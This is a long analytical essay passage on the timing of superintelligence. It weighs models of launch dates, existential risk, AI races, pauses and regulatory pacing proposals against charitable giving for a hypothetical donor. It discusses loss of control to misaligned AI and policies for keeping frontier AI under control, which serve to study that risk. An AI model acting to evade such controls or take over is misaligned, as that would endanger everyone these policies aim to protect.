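How fast safety research reduces the risk therefore matters a great deal, but Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured it. Gan built a scenario from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In it, a company that puts all its computing power into safety research halves the risk every 2.9 months. If the risk in Bostrom's model fell that quickly, a starting risk of 50% would justify a wait of only about 17 months, and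 the risk at launch would be below 1%. Two people who agree about ethics and about the present risk could still disagree about what to do next because they expect research to reduce the risk at different speeds.

The model also appears to overstate how many people would die during a short delay. A death rate of 1/40 implies about 200 million deaths a year, or 2.5% of the population, but the actual number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. Bostrom's figure gives the right average lifespan but places too many of the deaths in the next few years, because most people alive today are not yet old. With the actual death rate of about 0.8%, and research cutting the risk by 10% a year, waiting would be worthwhile today at any risk above about 6%, instead of 19%. This correction matters less for long waits, because the death rate of the people now alive will rise as they age.

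### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then added other things that people care about, starting with pure time preference, which means giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later. If people discount each year of life by 3% for every year they must wait for it, the distant centuries that superintelligence might provide lose most of their value, while the next few decades keep most of theirs. People then have less to gain from the gamble, so it is better to wait longer.

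A better life after launch instead favors launching sooner, because every year of waiting is a year of the worse life. But once life after launch is much better than life now, improving it further barely changes the best date, since people mainly want the best chance of reaching it at all. A better life can also reverse the effect of discounting, because impatient people don't want to wait for something much better than what they have.

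Finally, Bostrom accounted for people's caution about risking their lives. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or ends it immediately. He represented this by assuming that each extra year is worth less to someone who already expects many. His middle estimate, taken from studies in health economics, is that doubling the length of a life makes it only about 1.7 times as valuable.

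The next table shows what his formulas give when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting, life equally good after launch | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 3% discounting, life equally good | 11.3 years | 15% |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| 3% discounting, life ten times as good | 4.1 years | 32% |
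| 3% discounting, life twice as good, with caution | 8.4 years | 21% |

None of these changes leads to a wait of many decades or makes the risk at launch small. Moderately cautious people who care only about the present generation would still accept about a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

### Who gains most from an early launch

No single launch date can suit everyone, because a healthy 20-year-old can wait 20 years for safer technology and an 85-year-old probably can't. People who are poor or in constant pain also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Bostrom inferred that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch than weighing everyone equally. He found that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though a larger share of them are children, who have more time to wait.

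If the badly off deserve extra weight, the case for hurrying depends on who counts as badly off. The old deserve that weight if having few years left is a misfortune, and this favours speed. But the young deserve it if people who have already lived many years count as fortunate. Bostrom rejected this second view with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless treated, and there is only one dose. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim merely because he has lived for less time.

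Bostrom took more seriously the view that a life is like a cup that is full at about 70. On that view, a very long life is worth little more than a normal one, and a failed launch mostly harms the young, so it is better to wait much longer. He suspected that people find this plausible because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness. Even so, most old people value their remaining time. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. If medicine could restore youth, we would have even less reason to think life stops being valuable at 70.

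### Fast at first, then a pause

In the models so far, safety research always proceeds at the same speed. Bostrom thought it would go much faster once a system capable of AGI existed, because researchers could test that system and use it in their work. He expected very rapid progress for some weeks or months and fast progress for perhaps another year. After that, each further year would bring less progress, because researchers would already have solved the easier problems.

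If he is right, the best time to pause is after building such a system and before deploying it widely. It can also make sense to build the system faster, since that brings the most productive period of research closer. Bostrom summed up this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In most of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

Researchers could also use the pause to learn how dangerous the system is. In another model, the initial risk is unknown and could be anywhere from 1% to 99%, and researchers run a new test each time their work has reduced the risk by a fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails the test 30% of the time. These tests can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but they can identify very dangerous systems. The best plan in this model is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to continue working on it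 if it keeps failing. This does better than fixing a launch date in advance, but it only works if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

Bostrom's advice to hurry through the first stage depends on the late pause happening. If competition forces companies to deploy AGI as soon as they have it, they won't make up the research time lost by hurrying. He accepted that badly managed pauses can also do harm, for example by moving the work to less careful countries.

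### When wealth isn't worth the gamble

*The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the economist Charles Jones, reaches more cautious results because it starts with wealth instead of long life. In its simple model, a planner decides how long to use an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing extinction. The planner cares about a constant population living for ever, which is not a person-affecting view, but population size and the discount rate cancel out.

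The planner should keep using the AI as long as the extra growth is worth more than the lives at risk. Jones estimated that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore about as bad as losing 6% of consumption. Since the AI adds 10%, the planner should use it. But a year of life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and the planner should stop once it is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

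How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number, γ (gamma). When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount to their welfare, however rich they already are (logarithmic utility). The planner should then use the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times as rich, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. A higher γ means that extra consumption loses value faster, so the planner should stop sooner. When γ is 2, the planner should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. When γ is 3, that falls to 2.4 years, with a total risk of about 2%.

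Jones admitted that he had made up the 1% figure, and the result is very sensitive to it. If the yearly risk is 2%, the planner should never use the AI, even in the logarithmic case, because the risk is as bad as losing 12% of consumption and growth adds only 10%. When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth would not help much, because there is a limit to how good wealth can make a life and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. People with very little have more to gain from growth, so Jones expected them to accept more risk.

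Longer life is the important exception. The thousandth shirt adds almost nothing to a person's welfare, but an extra year of life doesn't lose its value in the same way, and years of life are also what extinction takes away. Jones found that if AI greatly reduces death rates, even large existential risks can be worth accepting. Bostrom's first formula shows why. If a successful launch doubled the 40 years that an average person has left, someone who valued every year equally would break even at a 50% risk of immediate death.

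Tom Houlden's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) extended Jones's model to allow for safety research during a pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in his code. In the corrected version, pausing is best in some cases.

The case for taking large risks on behalf of people alive today therefore depends much more on medicine than on wealth. Someone who expects AI to make people rich but not to stop ageing should accept a risk of only a few percent, or none at all.

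### Other ways to save the dying

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, deny that people must either gamble on superintelligence now or lose its benefits for ever. They agree that superintelligence could cure ageing, and say that never building it would be a tragedy. But they think a superintelligence built in haste would almost certainly kill everyone, including the sick people it was supposed to save. They recommend biomedical research, AI that does only medical work, and preserving the brains of people who die so that doctors can revive them later.

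Bostrom agreed that a cure for ageing from any source would strengthen the case for delay. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, humanity could spend 50 years on safety research with fewer deaths than a ten-year delay would cause now. Several readers criticised him for not estimating how likely such a breakthrough is. He replied that research on ageing has made slow progress so far. He also thought there was a decent chance that existing methods of brain preservation work, but almost nobody uses them.

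In his reply, he explains why these alternatives haven't yet reduced the harm of delay, but not why a donor should ignore them. If doctors could eventually revive half of the people who die before the launch, waiting would lead to roughly half as many permanent deaths. In the case where research cuts the risk by 10% a year, it would then be worth waiting until the risk fell to 10% or less, instead of 19%. Someone who wants to help the people now dying may do better to fund research on ageing or brain preservation than to hasten superintelligence, since neither kind of research adds to the risk of extinction.

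Bostrom disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mostly about facts. Under Bostrom's own formula, waiting is better if a launch is almost certain to kill everyone and more research would soon make it much safer. If research would never help, then under the first model it is better never to launch when the risk is above 97%.

### Consent and children

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objected that Bostrom had measured how long and how well people would live, but not what they want. He thought that most people, if asked what risk of extinction they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95% or even 1%. He proposed that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and was shocked that Bostrom's paper didn't mention consent. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly complain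 that nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they would endanger their families for a possible cure.

Bostrom intended his models to inform whoever decides, just as an analysis of the risks can inform a patient who makes the final decision about surgery. That is a fair description of the models, but it doesn't answer Häggström, because a patient who chooses surgery doesn't put everyone else at risk.

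People also want their children and grandchildren to live. Bostrom argued that this roughly cancels out, because old people who love their grandchildren have a reason to wait and young people who love their grandparents have a reason to hurry. But people also care about descendants who aren't born yet, and many want humanity to continue after they die. One reader supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, even this fairly weak concern for the future would extend Bostrom's recommended wait from 9 years to almost 20, and reduce the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

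Häggström suspected that the paper's narrow scope would let Bostrom encourage acceleration and then deny having recommended it. Bostrom did write that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy. He also said that he doesn't hold the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view. He added that most governments do far more for their present citizens than for people who might live thousands of years from now. The models don't help to settle whether the person-affecting view is reasonable.

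### A long life for a few

Bostrom's models add up years of life regardless of who gets them. In a footnote, he said the probability of everyone dying could also be read as the share of the population that dies. One reader concluded that, under the first model, it would also be acceptable to kill 97% of humanity for certain if the remaining 3% could then live for slightly more than 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, yet it seems better than a 97% chance of killing everyone, since the survivors could have children and carry on civilisation.

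Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable, only shown that life expectancy would rise, and that his later models were more cautious. He also saw a moral difference between killing people and allowing technology to progress, and pointed out that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. The reader answered that the later models still allow very high risks. For example, when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best launch date leaves a 32% chance that everyone dies.

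The reader seems right that the problem goes beyond the first model. Caution about one's own lifespan lowers the acceptable risk in Bostrom's models, but it doesn't explain why it would be wrong to kill some people so that others can live longer. Someone who thinks that is wrong needs a limit on the risk one group may impose on another, and that limit can't be derived from average life expectancy.

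Another reader complained that the models treat death as the worst possible outcome, though a failed launch might leave people enslaved forever. If failure were as bad as success is good, the threshold in the first model would fall from 97% to about 49%. But Bostrom noted that an AI with bad goals might not kill everyone, in which case people could accept a higher chance of building one.

### From a launch date to a donation

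Bostrom's models calculate the best launch date for the whole world, as if somebody could set it. To use them, Ana would need to know when superintelligence would arrive if she did nothing. If it would arrive while the risk is still high and falling quickly, hastening it would shorten even the lives of people alive today. Hastening it would help them only if it would otherwise arrive after the best date.

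Close to the best launch date, small changes in timing hardly matter. When the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, launching at the best time gives people an average of about 910 more years of life. Launching a year earlier or later would reduce that gain by less than two years, while lowering the risk at launch by one percentage point would increase it by about 11. Speed matters more when the risk is already low. If it starts at 5%, a year's delay lowers life expectancy by about 25 years, and a one-point reduction in risk raises it by only 14.

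Ana can also compare both options with her mosquito nets, which would save ten people. About two people die every second, so if superintelligence would end ordinary deaths, she could match the nets by bringing it forward by five seconds, provided she added no risk. She could also match them by reducing the risk of extinction by one in 800 million. The prospect of living for 1,400 years doesn't favour speed over nets, because a child whom a net keeps alive until superintelligence arrives would gain the same centuries as an old man saved by an earlier launch. Her choice depends on whether $50,000 can buy five seconds or a one-in-800-million reduction in risk, and she can't learn that from a model of the best launch date.

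## Does faster AI progress raise or lower existential risk?

Hastening superintelligence might raise existential risk, or it might lower it by ending other dangers sooner. On the impersonal view, Ana's choice depends mainly on which effect is larger.

### Time in danger and dangerous steps

State risk accumulates with the time spent in a dangerous condition. As long as several countries keep nuclear weapons, every year brings some chance of a war that ends civilisation. Step risk is incurred once, by making a transition such as launching superintelligence. Gan compares the two to mountaineering, where climbers face some risk from each day they spend high up and some from each stretch they climb.

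Faster AI progress reduces state risk because humanity spends less time exposed to it. It doesn't change the step risk if launching is equally dangerous on any date. But if safety research makes a launch safer every year, launching earlier raises the step risk.

Suppose that other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe a year, that superintelligence would end them, and that launching it has an 8% chance of causing such a catastrophe itself. If humanity launches it in 50 years, the risk during the wait is 4.9%, and the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is about 87.5%. If humanity launches it in 25 years, the risk during the wait is only 2.5%, so the overall chance of survival is higher if the launch risk is below about 10.3%. Halving the wait therefore improves the odds only if it raises the launch risk by less than about 2.3 percentage points.

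The result changes greatly with the background risk.

| Background risk per year | Risk over 50 years | Risk over 25 years | Rise in an 8% step risk that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.2 points |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 2.3 points |
| 1% | 39.5% | 22.2% | 20 points |

Someone who thinks engineered pandemics or nuclear war could easily destroy humanity this century has a much stronger reason to hasten superintelligence than someone who thinks AI is the only serious danger. But that reason holds only if superintelligence would remove the other dangers. If countries keep their nuclear arsenals after it arrives, launching it earlier doesn't shorten the time humanity is exposed to nuclear war.

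### When to stop waiting

Gan uses a version of a general rule that Damon Binder worked out in 2021. Binder assumed that a successful AI launch secures humanity's whole future and a failed one ends it. Under that assumption, humanity should keep waiting while another year of research raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than the yearly background risk. With a background risk of 0.1% and a 92% chance of success, a year of research has to raise that chance by only about 0.09 percentage points to make waiting worthwhile.

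If the background risk is b a year and research cuts the step risk by a constant fraction r a year, the rule is to launch when the step risk falls to about

b/(b + r).

With b at 0.1% and r at 10%, humanity would launch under Binder's rule when the risk is about 1%. Starting from a risk of 8%, that would mean waiting about 20 years. With the same pace of research, humanity would launch at a risk of 19% under Bostrom's model for people alive now, because that model includes the ordinary deaths during the wait, while Binder's rule includes only the chance of losing the future.

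If the background risk never falls towards zero, the rule also implies that humanity should eventually launch superintelligence, however dangerous it remains, because waiting forever would mean certain catastrophe from something else.

A government that fears a nuclear attack might put its own yearly risk at 1%. By the same formula, it should launch its AI once the step risk falls to about 9%. Binder saw that a safety advance could therefore backfire. If a newly published technique cut the step risk from 12% to 8%, the government might launch at once, though humanity would do better to wait for 1%. But the technique makes things worse only if the government would otherwise have waited until the risk was below 8%, perhaps because an international agreement came first. If it would have launched at 9% anyway, the technique still helps.

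### Hurrying through the time of perils

Binder's simplest case has a fixed background risk, but technologies such as nuclear weapons and better vaccines change that risk, the first by raising it and the second by lowering it. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) asked how faster progress in technology as a whole affects humanity's chances of survival. They concluded that people who care about long-term survival should usually want to speed up technological progress.

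In their basic model, the yearly risk δ depends only on the level of technology, A. Technology keeps advancing, so humanity passes through each level once. The total risk is

X = ∫ δ(A)/g(A) dA,

where g(A) is how fast technology advances at level A, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−X). Faster progress lowers X because humanity spends less time at each level.

Suppose humanity has to pass through three stages of 50 years each, with yearly risks of 0.1%, 0.5% and 0.1%, and is safe afterwards. Its chance of survival is 70%. If technology advances twice as fast, each stage lasts 25 years and the chance rises to 84%. Risk over the next few decades would still go up, because the most dangerous stage would begin 25 years sooner. People living through the change might therefore think that it had made the world more dangerous, even though it had lowered the total risk.

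Stopping technological progress is the worst choice in this model. If technology stayed at the first stage, the 0.1% yearly risk would persist, and humanity would have less than an even chance of lasting 700 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

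All of this holds only if the danger eventually fades. If it doesn't, X is infinite and a temporary burst of progress makes no difference, because humanity is doomed however fast it progresses. Technology has probably made the world more dangerous so far, so it isn't obvious why the trend should reverse. They argue that it could because safety is a luxury. As in Jones's model, people gain less from extra consumption as they get richer and have more to lose, so a rich society will give up more for safety. Risk would then rise and later fall as societies grow richer, as some economists think pollution does (a pattern known as a Kuznets curve).

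They add this to the model by letting a planner use only a fraction x of what technology could produce. The yearly risk is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the productivity of technology and β is larger than α, so risk rises as technology improves and falls as the planner uses less of it. For example, if α is 1, β is 2, technology becomes four times as productive and the planner uses only a third of its potential, people still consume a third more than before, while the yearly risk falls by more than half. The planner doesn't have to care much about the distant future to choose this path, but extra consumption has to lose its value quickly enough as people get richer.

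Growth that people expect also lowers the risk today, because they have more reason to protect a richer future.

### Where the growth argument fails

The philosopher David Thorstad objected to an earlier version of the model, in which consumption drives the risk, according to a *Summary* of his work on the EA Forum. He thought that technology drives the most worrying risks, so a society can't necessarily escape them by consuming less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model avoids this criticism because risk in it rises with technology itself. But the planner in the newer model can still always reduce the risk by giving up some consumption, and it is doubtful that this would work with superintelligence. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, society can avoid the danger only by not building it.

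The argument also holds only if safety measures keep up with technology. Suppose the yearly risk is the level of dangerous technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks on a fixed schedule, as (1 + t)^(−2). If the technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, total risk adds up to 2 and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, total risk grows without limit and catastrophe is certain. AI could resemble the second case, because laws, treaties and careful experiments take time and won't necessarily arrive a year earlier if the next AI system does.

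Finally, the basic model includes only state risk. In conference slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) also considered risk that comes from the act of developing technology, such as running an experiment in a virology laboratory. Doubling the speed of research halves the number of years it takes. If it also doubles the yearly risk, the total risk stays the same. This happens if the danger of each experiment doesn't depend on when it takes place. But if doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk, the total doubles. That could happen if researchers have no time to learn from one experiment before starting the next.

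When both state and step risks are present, there may be a speed that minimizes the total risk. Suppose that at today's speed state risks add up to 0.05 and step risks to 0.08. If step risks are proportional to speed and state risks are inversely proportional to it, the best speed is about 21% slower than today's, though slowing down that much reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 12.2% to 11.9%. If state risks add up to 0.20 instead, the best speed is about 58% faster than today's.

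By December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner were writing that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This result is easy to overstate. The business blog 2PM concluded in *Strategy* (2026) that slowing down usually raises total risk wherever some danger already exists, yet a passage it quotes from their paper allows that slowing down could lower it. The result suggests that some growth is typically safer than none, but it doesn't show that the present speed is too slow.

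A more basic problem for Ana is that the growth argument is about speeding up all technologies together, and a job at an AI company would speed up only AI.

### Choosing which technologies come first

Differential technological development means favouring protective technologies over dangerous ones, rather than choosing one speed for everything. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

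In the worked example, if humanity still launches in 50 years but safety research cuts the step risk from 8% to 5.7%, its chance of survival rises as much as if it launched in 25 years with no extra risk. Safety research would also help even if superintelligence didn't end every other danger.

Gan models one policy of this kind, which he calls a safety floor. It requires AI companies to move computing power from serving customers to safety research, and lets capability research, the work of making AI more powerful, continue at its usual pace. If the safety research turns out to be useless, customers lose some services but the risk of catastrophe stays the same. Slowing AI progress in that situation would raise the risk, since people would spend longer with dangerous systems and learn nothing.

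In practice it can be hard to tell which technologies protect people. A regulator can detect large amounts of computing power and distinguish training a model from running it for customers. Gan, citing the AI Futures Project, notes that it is harder to distinguish safety research from capability research. A company required to do more safety research could relabel some of its other work, and some real safety research might also make AI more capable.

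### What a year of safety research could buy

How much a slowdown helps depends on how productive safety research is, which has not been measured, so Gan asked what a regulator could promise without knowing that productivity. His scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. In his scenario, full-speed development would take 18 months and have a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of control over AI.

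The regulator promises to keep the risk below a monthly ceiling of about 1.6% for each of three companies, and not to delay any stage of development by more than 12 months, so that a foreign rival can't catch up. By the end, safety research has to make the most advanced model about 57 times less dangerous than it would otherwise be, which means halving the risk nearly six times. This takes 17.2 months at the scenario's fastest pace of 2.9 months per halving. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of delay it allows. It can't keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

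Under Gan's main policy, companies do only safety research for a year, then follow the full-speed development schedule one year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so the delayed development takes an eighth of their computing power instead of half, and they use the rest for safety. Both promises hold under this policy if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the risk of catastrophe is 8%.

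| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Risk of catastrophe | Services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | As assumed | 75% | None |
| One year of safety research, then all spare computing power to safety | 69% of assumed level | 8% | 13% |
| Same policy | As assumed | 2% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then some spare computing power to safety | As assumed | 8% | 4.1% |

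Customers would lose all services for the first 30 months. The loss over the full five years would be only 13% because services would then return to full-speed levels, which are by far the largest in the scenario.

The inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. The project guessed that a strict system of safety assessments would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated that system as a one-year pause and set the productivity of research to match this reduction. The scenario therefore assumes that a year of safety work is very valuable. It shows how the regulator could use the year well, but it gives people who doubt that the year would help no reason to change their minds.

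Many people would also consider 75% too high. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. Lower figures don't change how productive research must be in his model, provided the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion. But they do reduce the benefit relative to what customers give up.

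Gan and Bostrom also disagree about when to pause. Bostrom wanted to pause once a very capable system exists. In Gan's scenario it is usually best to pause at the start, because the first model is fairly safe to keep and whatever researchers learn protects people from every later one. Waiting helps noticeably only if later models make safety research much more productive and half of what researchers learn early goes out of date. In that case, if productivity triples by the end, the best pause begins after about nine months. It leaves a 27% risk, only slightly lower than the 30% from pausing immediately, and it relies on someone stopping in time.

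### How slowing down can backfire

A country that slows down may lose its lead. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country's advantage at four to eight months and estimates that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely. Gan based his deadline on that estimate. If the estimate is right, the leader could spend a year on safety work without any agreement and not fall behind, but it probably couldn't spend five.

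Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that racing is dangerous too. The country that starts the race may lose it. Fear of a sudden shift in power could start a war, especially if each side thinks the other might soon be able to destroy its nuclear weapons. Governments may also hand more military decisions to AI to save time. The winner may lose control of what it builds, in which case it gains nothing by being first and everyone else suffers too.

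Competition between companies creates a similar problem. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more companies, the companies put more of them into speed, and disaster becomes more likely. If the market is large enough, companies race even though they expect building AGI to do them more harm than good, presumably because each would rather build it first than let a rival do so.

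*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), also by Gan, tries to separate the reasons companies race. They compete to be first, and each ignores the danger it creates for the others. In his model, removing the competition to be first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and coordinating. Complete openness would also slow companies to the coordinated pace, because no company can gain a lead from a discovery that all its rivals receive at once. But real companies keep some research private and release the rest late, and openness also helps foreign rivals.

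These models suggest that one careful company can do little by slowing down alone, which is close to what Legg told Yudkowsky in 2008. They also weaken the case for starting another company to win the race responsibly. In Gan's model, adding companies can lead each to spend a smaller share on capability research, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

Slowing down can also leave a large stock of unused computing power. If chips keep improving during a pause, AI may advance dangerously fast once the pause ends. If computing power doubled every six months, there would be about a thousand times as much after a five-year pause. But Gan finds that if each step is equally dangerous at any speed, companies that catch up quickly spend less time with each dangerous model. In that case, a 12-month pause at the start of his scenario would lower the risk by nearly five percentage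 points, even if safety research achieved nothing. If moving faster makes each step more dangerous, the pause could raise the risk instead. Gan's model doesn't establish which assumption is right.

More computing power also makes it easier for countries to cheat. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers an agreement in which the United States and China pause development in 2035 and resume in 2040. With each year of the pause, a secret project needs less time to reach the level at which everyone stopped, so the other country has less time to discover it and respond, even if inspectors are as good as ever. The danger is greater when the two countries are equally advanced, because a country that cheats doesn't have to catch up first.

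Gan still considers agreements possible. Rivals have made them before, and cooperation is easier when only two countries have to agree and both have a lot to lose. If both continue safety research during the pause, neither has to give up progress to the other, and both have less to gain by cheating. His results favour a temporary agreement that includes shared safety work over one that only forbids development and relies on trust.

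On the growth argument, a permanent ban would leave humanity exposed to every existing danger without the technologies that might end them. But the proposals Gan studies need only a few years of delay, and at a background risk of 0.1% a year, one or two years would add only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points of risk. If a longer delay could remove the entire 8% step risk, it would be worthwhile for up to 83 years. The serious worry is that a pause might never end, because the people who benefit from it gain the power to renew it or because nobody can agree that superintelligence has become safe enough.

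### The calls for pacing in 2026

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published *How to Pace the US Frontier*, which set out four options for American regulators. Gan describes them:

- a temporary pause in improving the most advanced models, with all computing power going to customers;
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, such as 70% and 25%;
- a rule that companies may use only older models for their own AI research, for example models at least nine months old;
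- a limit on the existential risk that each company may create, such as 1% a month, with outside assessors to judge it.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar case the next month in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that slower progress could allow another year or two for safety research and testing. He also thought today's models make such research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If so, a short delay could achieve a lot. Gan replies that a regulator needs a figure, and that Amodei is optimistic but doesn't give one.

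The four options differ in how reliably they reduce risk. When Gan tested them under ten assumptions about safety research, minimum shares of computing power always lowered the risk, by 15 to 71 percentage points. Making companies use older models lowered it by as much as 36 points or raised it by as much as 12, because that rule adds most of its delay late, when the models are most dangerous. His version of the monthly limit lowered it by as much as 74 points or raised it by as much as 24. A monthly limit also allows more risk than it appears to. If three companies stayed exactly at Gan's limit for 30 months, the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than in his full-speed case.

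Opponents of slowing AI mostly cite competition with China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AGI. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for measures to speed up American innovation and slow America's rivals. Donald Trump, whom Rendall and colleagues quote as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", has promised to keep the United States ahead of China and everyone else.

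In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues answered that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but that the United States could provoke it into doing so. They recommended that the United States improve safety at home and seek cooperation abroad. The dispute is partly about facts that are hard for outsiders to check, including how far behind China is and how it would respond if American companies slowed down.

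In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a voluntary agreement between companies, which might seem easier than regulation or a treaty, does not slow the race if each company can still decide how much of its computing power goes into building more capable AI.

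## How much can one donor or worker change?

Even if Ana knew whether faster or slower AI would be better for the world, she would still need to know how much her own money or work could change its pace. This section compares what a $1 million gift would do under each option. Her $50,000 would do about a twentieth as much. The comparison includes only the 8.2 billion people now alive.

### What $1 million buys at a proven charity

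GiveWell (2017, updated April 2025) estimated that its top charities save a life for roughly $3,500 to $5,500, based on 2021 figures. At those costs, $1 million prevents about 180 to 290 deaths.

More recent totals lead to a similar estimate. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, the organisation directed $427 million to programmes in the year to January 2026 and expected them to save about 86,000 lives, or one for every $5,000. This overstates the cost of saving a life, because the $427 million includes money for research, family planning and raising incomes, while GiveWell counted lives saved only for grants that had preventing deaths as a primary aim. At $5,000 per life, $1 million would prevent about 200 deaths.

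GiveWell estimated in 2024 that a programme in Nigeria that gives children preventive malaria medicine each month during the rainy season could save a life for about $3,000. Each monthly round costs $1.37 and the average child gets 4.4 rounds, so protecting a child for a season costs about $6, and $3,000 protects about 500 children. GiveWell combines this cost with the number of children malaria would otherwise kill, how well the medicine works, and how other funders might react. The estimate implies that one of the 500 children would have died without the medicine.

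Charities can make saving a life look very cheap by ignoring the other 499. One fundraising campaign claimed that every $10 mosquito net saves a life. The economist Jeffrey Sachs more carefully estimated $200 per life, assuming that 100 nets save one child a year for five years, but he didn't allow for unused nets.

GiveWell warns against taking its own estimates literally. Researchers often test a programme in places that suit it unusually well, so GiveWell marks down the results by a rough amount. It also has to decide how much a higher income is worth compared with a life. In a podcast, GiveWell put the cost of saving a life with vitamin A supplements at $1,000 to $8,500, depending on the place, and said the evidence is less straightforward than its 11 large trials suggest. In 2011 it found that a published estimate for another health programme was wrong by a factor of about 100. GiveWell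 (2026) plans to study why malaria hasn't declined despite more than $1 billion in GiveWell funding for prevention.

GiveWell could still use an extra $1 million. It raised $616 million in 2025, more than it granted, but it tries to start each year with enough money for that year's grants, so a gift now mostly funds next year's. It expects its grants to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. More than four million young children die each year in low- and middle-income countries, and cuts in foreign aid have left new funding gaps. The cost per life saved may rise as GiveWell uses up the cheapest opportunities, but nothing suggests a hundredfold rise.

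### How many seconds $1 million buys

The simplest way to estimate Ana's effect on the arrival of superintelligence is to compare her gift with what everyone else spends. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. If progress is proportional to spending, $1 million brings superintelligence forward by 1/725,000 of a year, or about 43 seconds. If superintelligence prevented all 170,000 ordinary deaths a day as soon as it arrived, getting it 43 seconds sooner would save about 86 people, fewer than half as many as the charity would save. Raising extinction risk by about one in 100 million would cancel that gain.

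Most of the assumptions behind this figure make hastening look better than it is. Doubling the budget probably doesn't double the pace, because chips, electricity and experienced engineers are scarce, and extra spending partly goes to raising their prices. If a 1% larger budget made progress only 0.3% faster, $1 million would buy 13 seconds. The $725 billion also leaves out spending by every other company and government. And an AI company that can raise billions from investors may raise $1 million less from them if Ana gives it the money.

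Growth in spending also matters. Suppose superintelligence arrives once total investment reaches a certain level. An extra $1 million today then replaces the last $1 million the companies would have spent to reach it. If their annual spending has doubled by then, superintelligence arrives only 22 seconds sooner. New treatments would also take time to reach everyone, so even a real gain of 22 seconds might save far fewer than 43 people.

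Other errors make the estimate of the gift's effect too low. Much of the $725 billion pays for data centres that serve customers, so $1 million for a neglected research problem might hasten progress several times as much as an average $1 million of that spending. A discovery that made all later research faster could hasten it even more. But even if the gift added no risk, it would have to be more than twice as effective as average spending to match the nets.

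The size of Ana's share doesn't determine whether hastening the singularity helps or harms people now alive. If hastening it by a year would add more than the break-even 0.8 percentage points of extinction risk, hastening it by a second would also harm them on balance.

### What it costs to lower extinction risk

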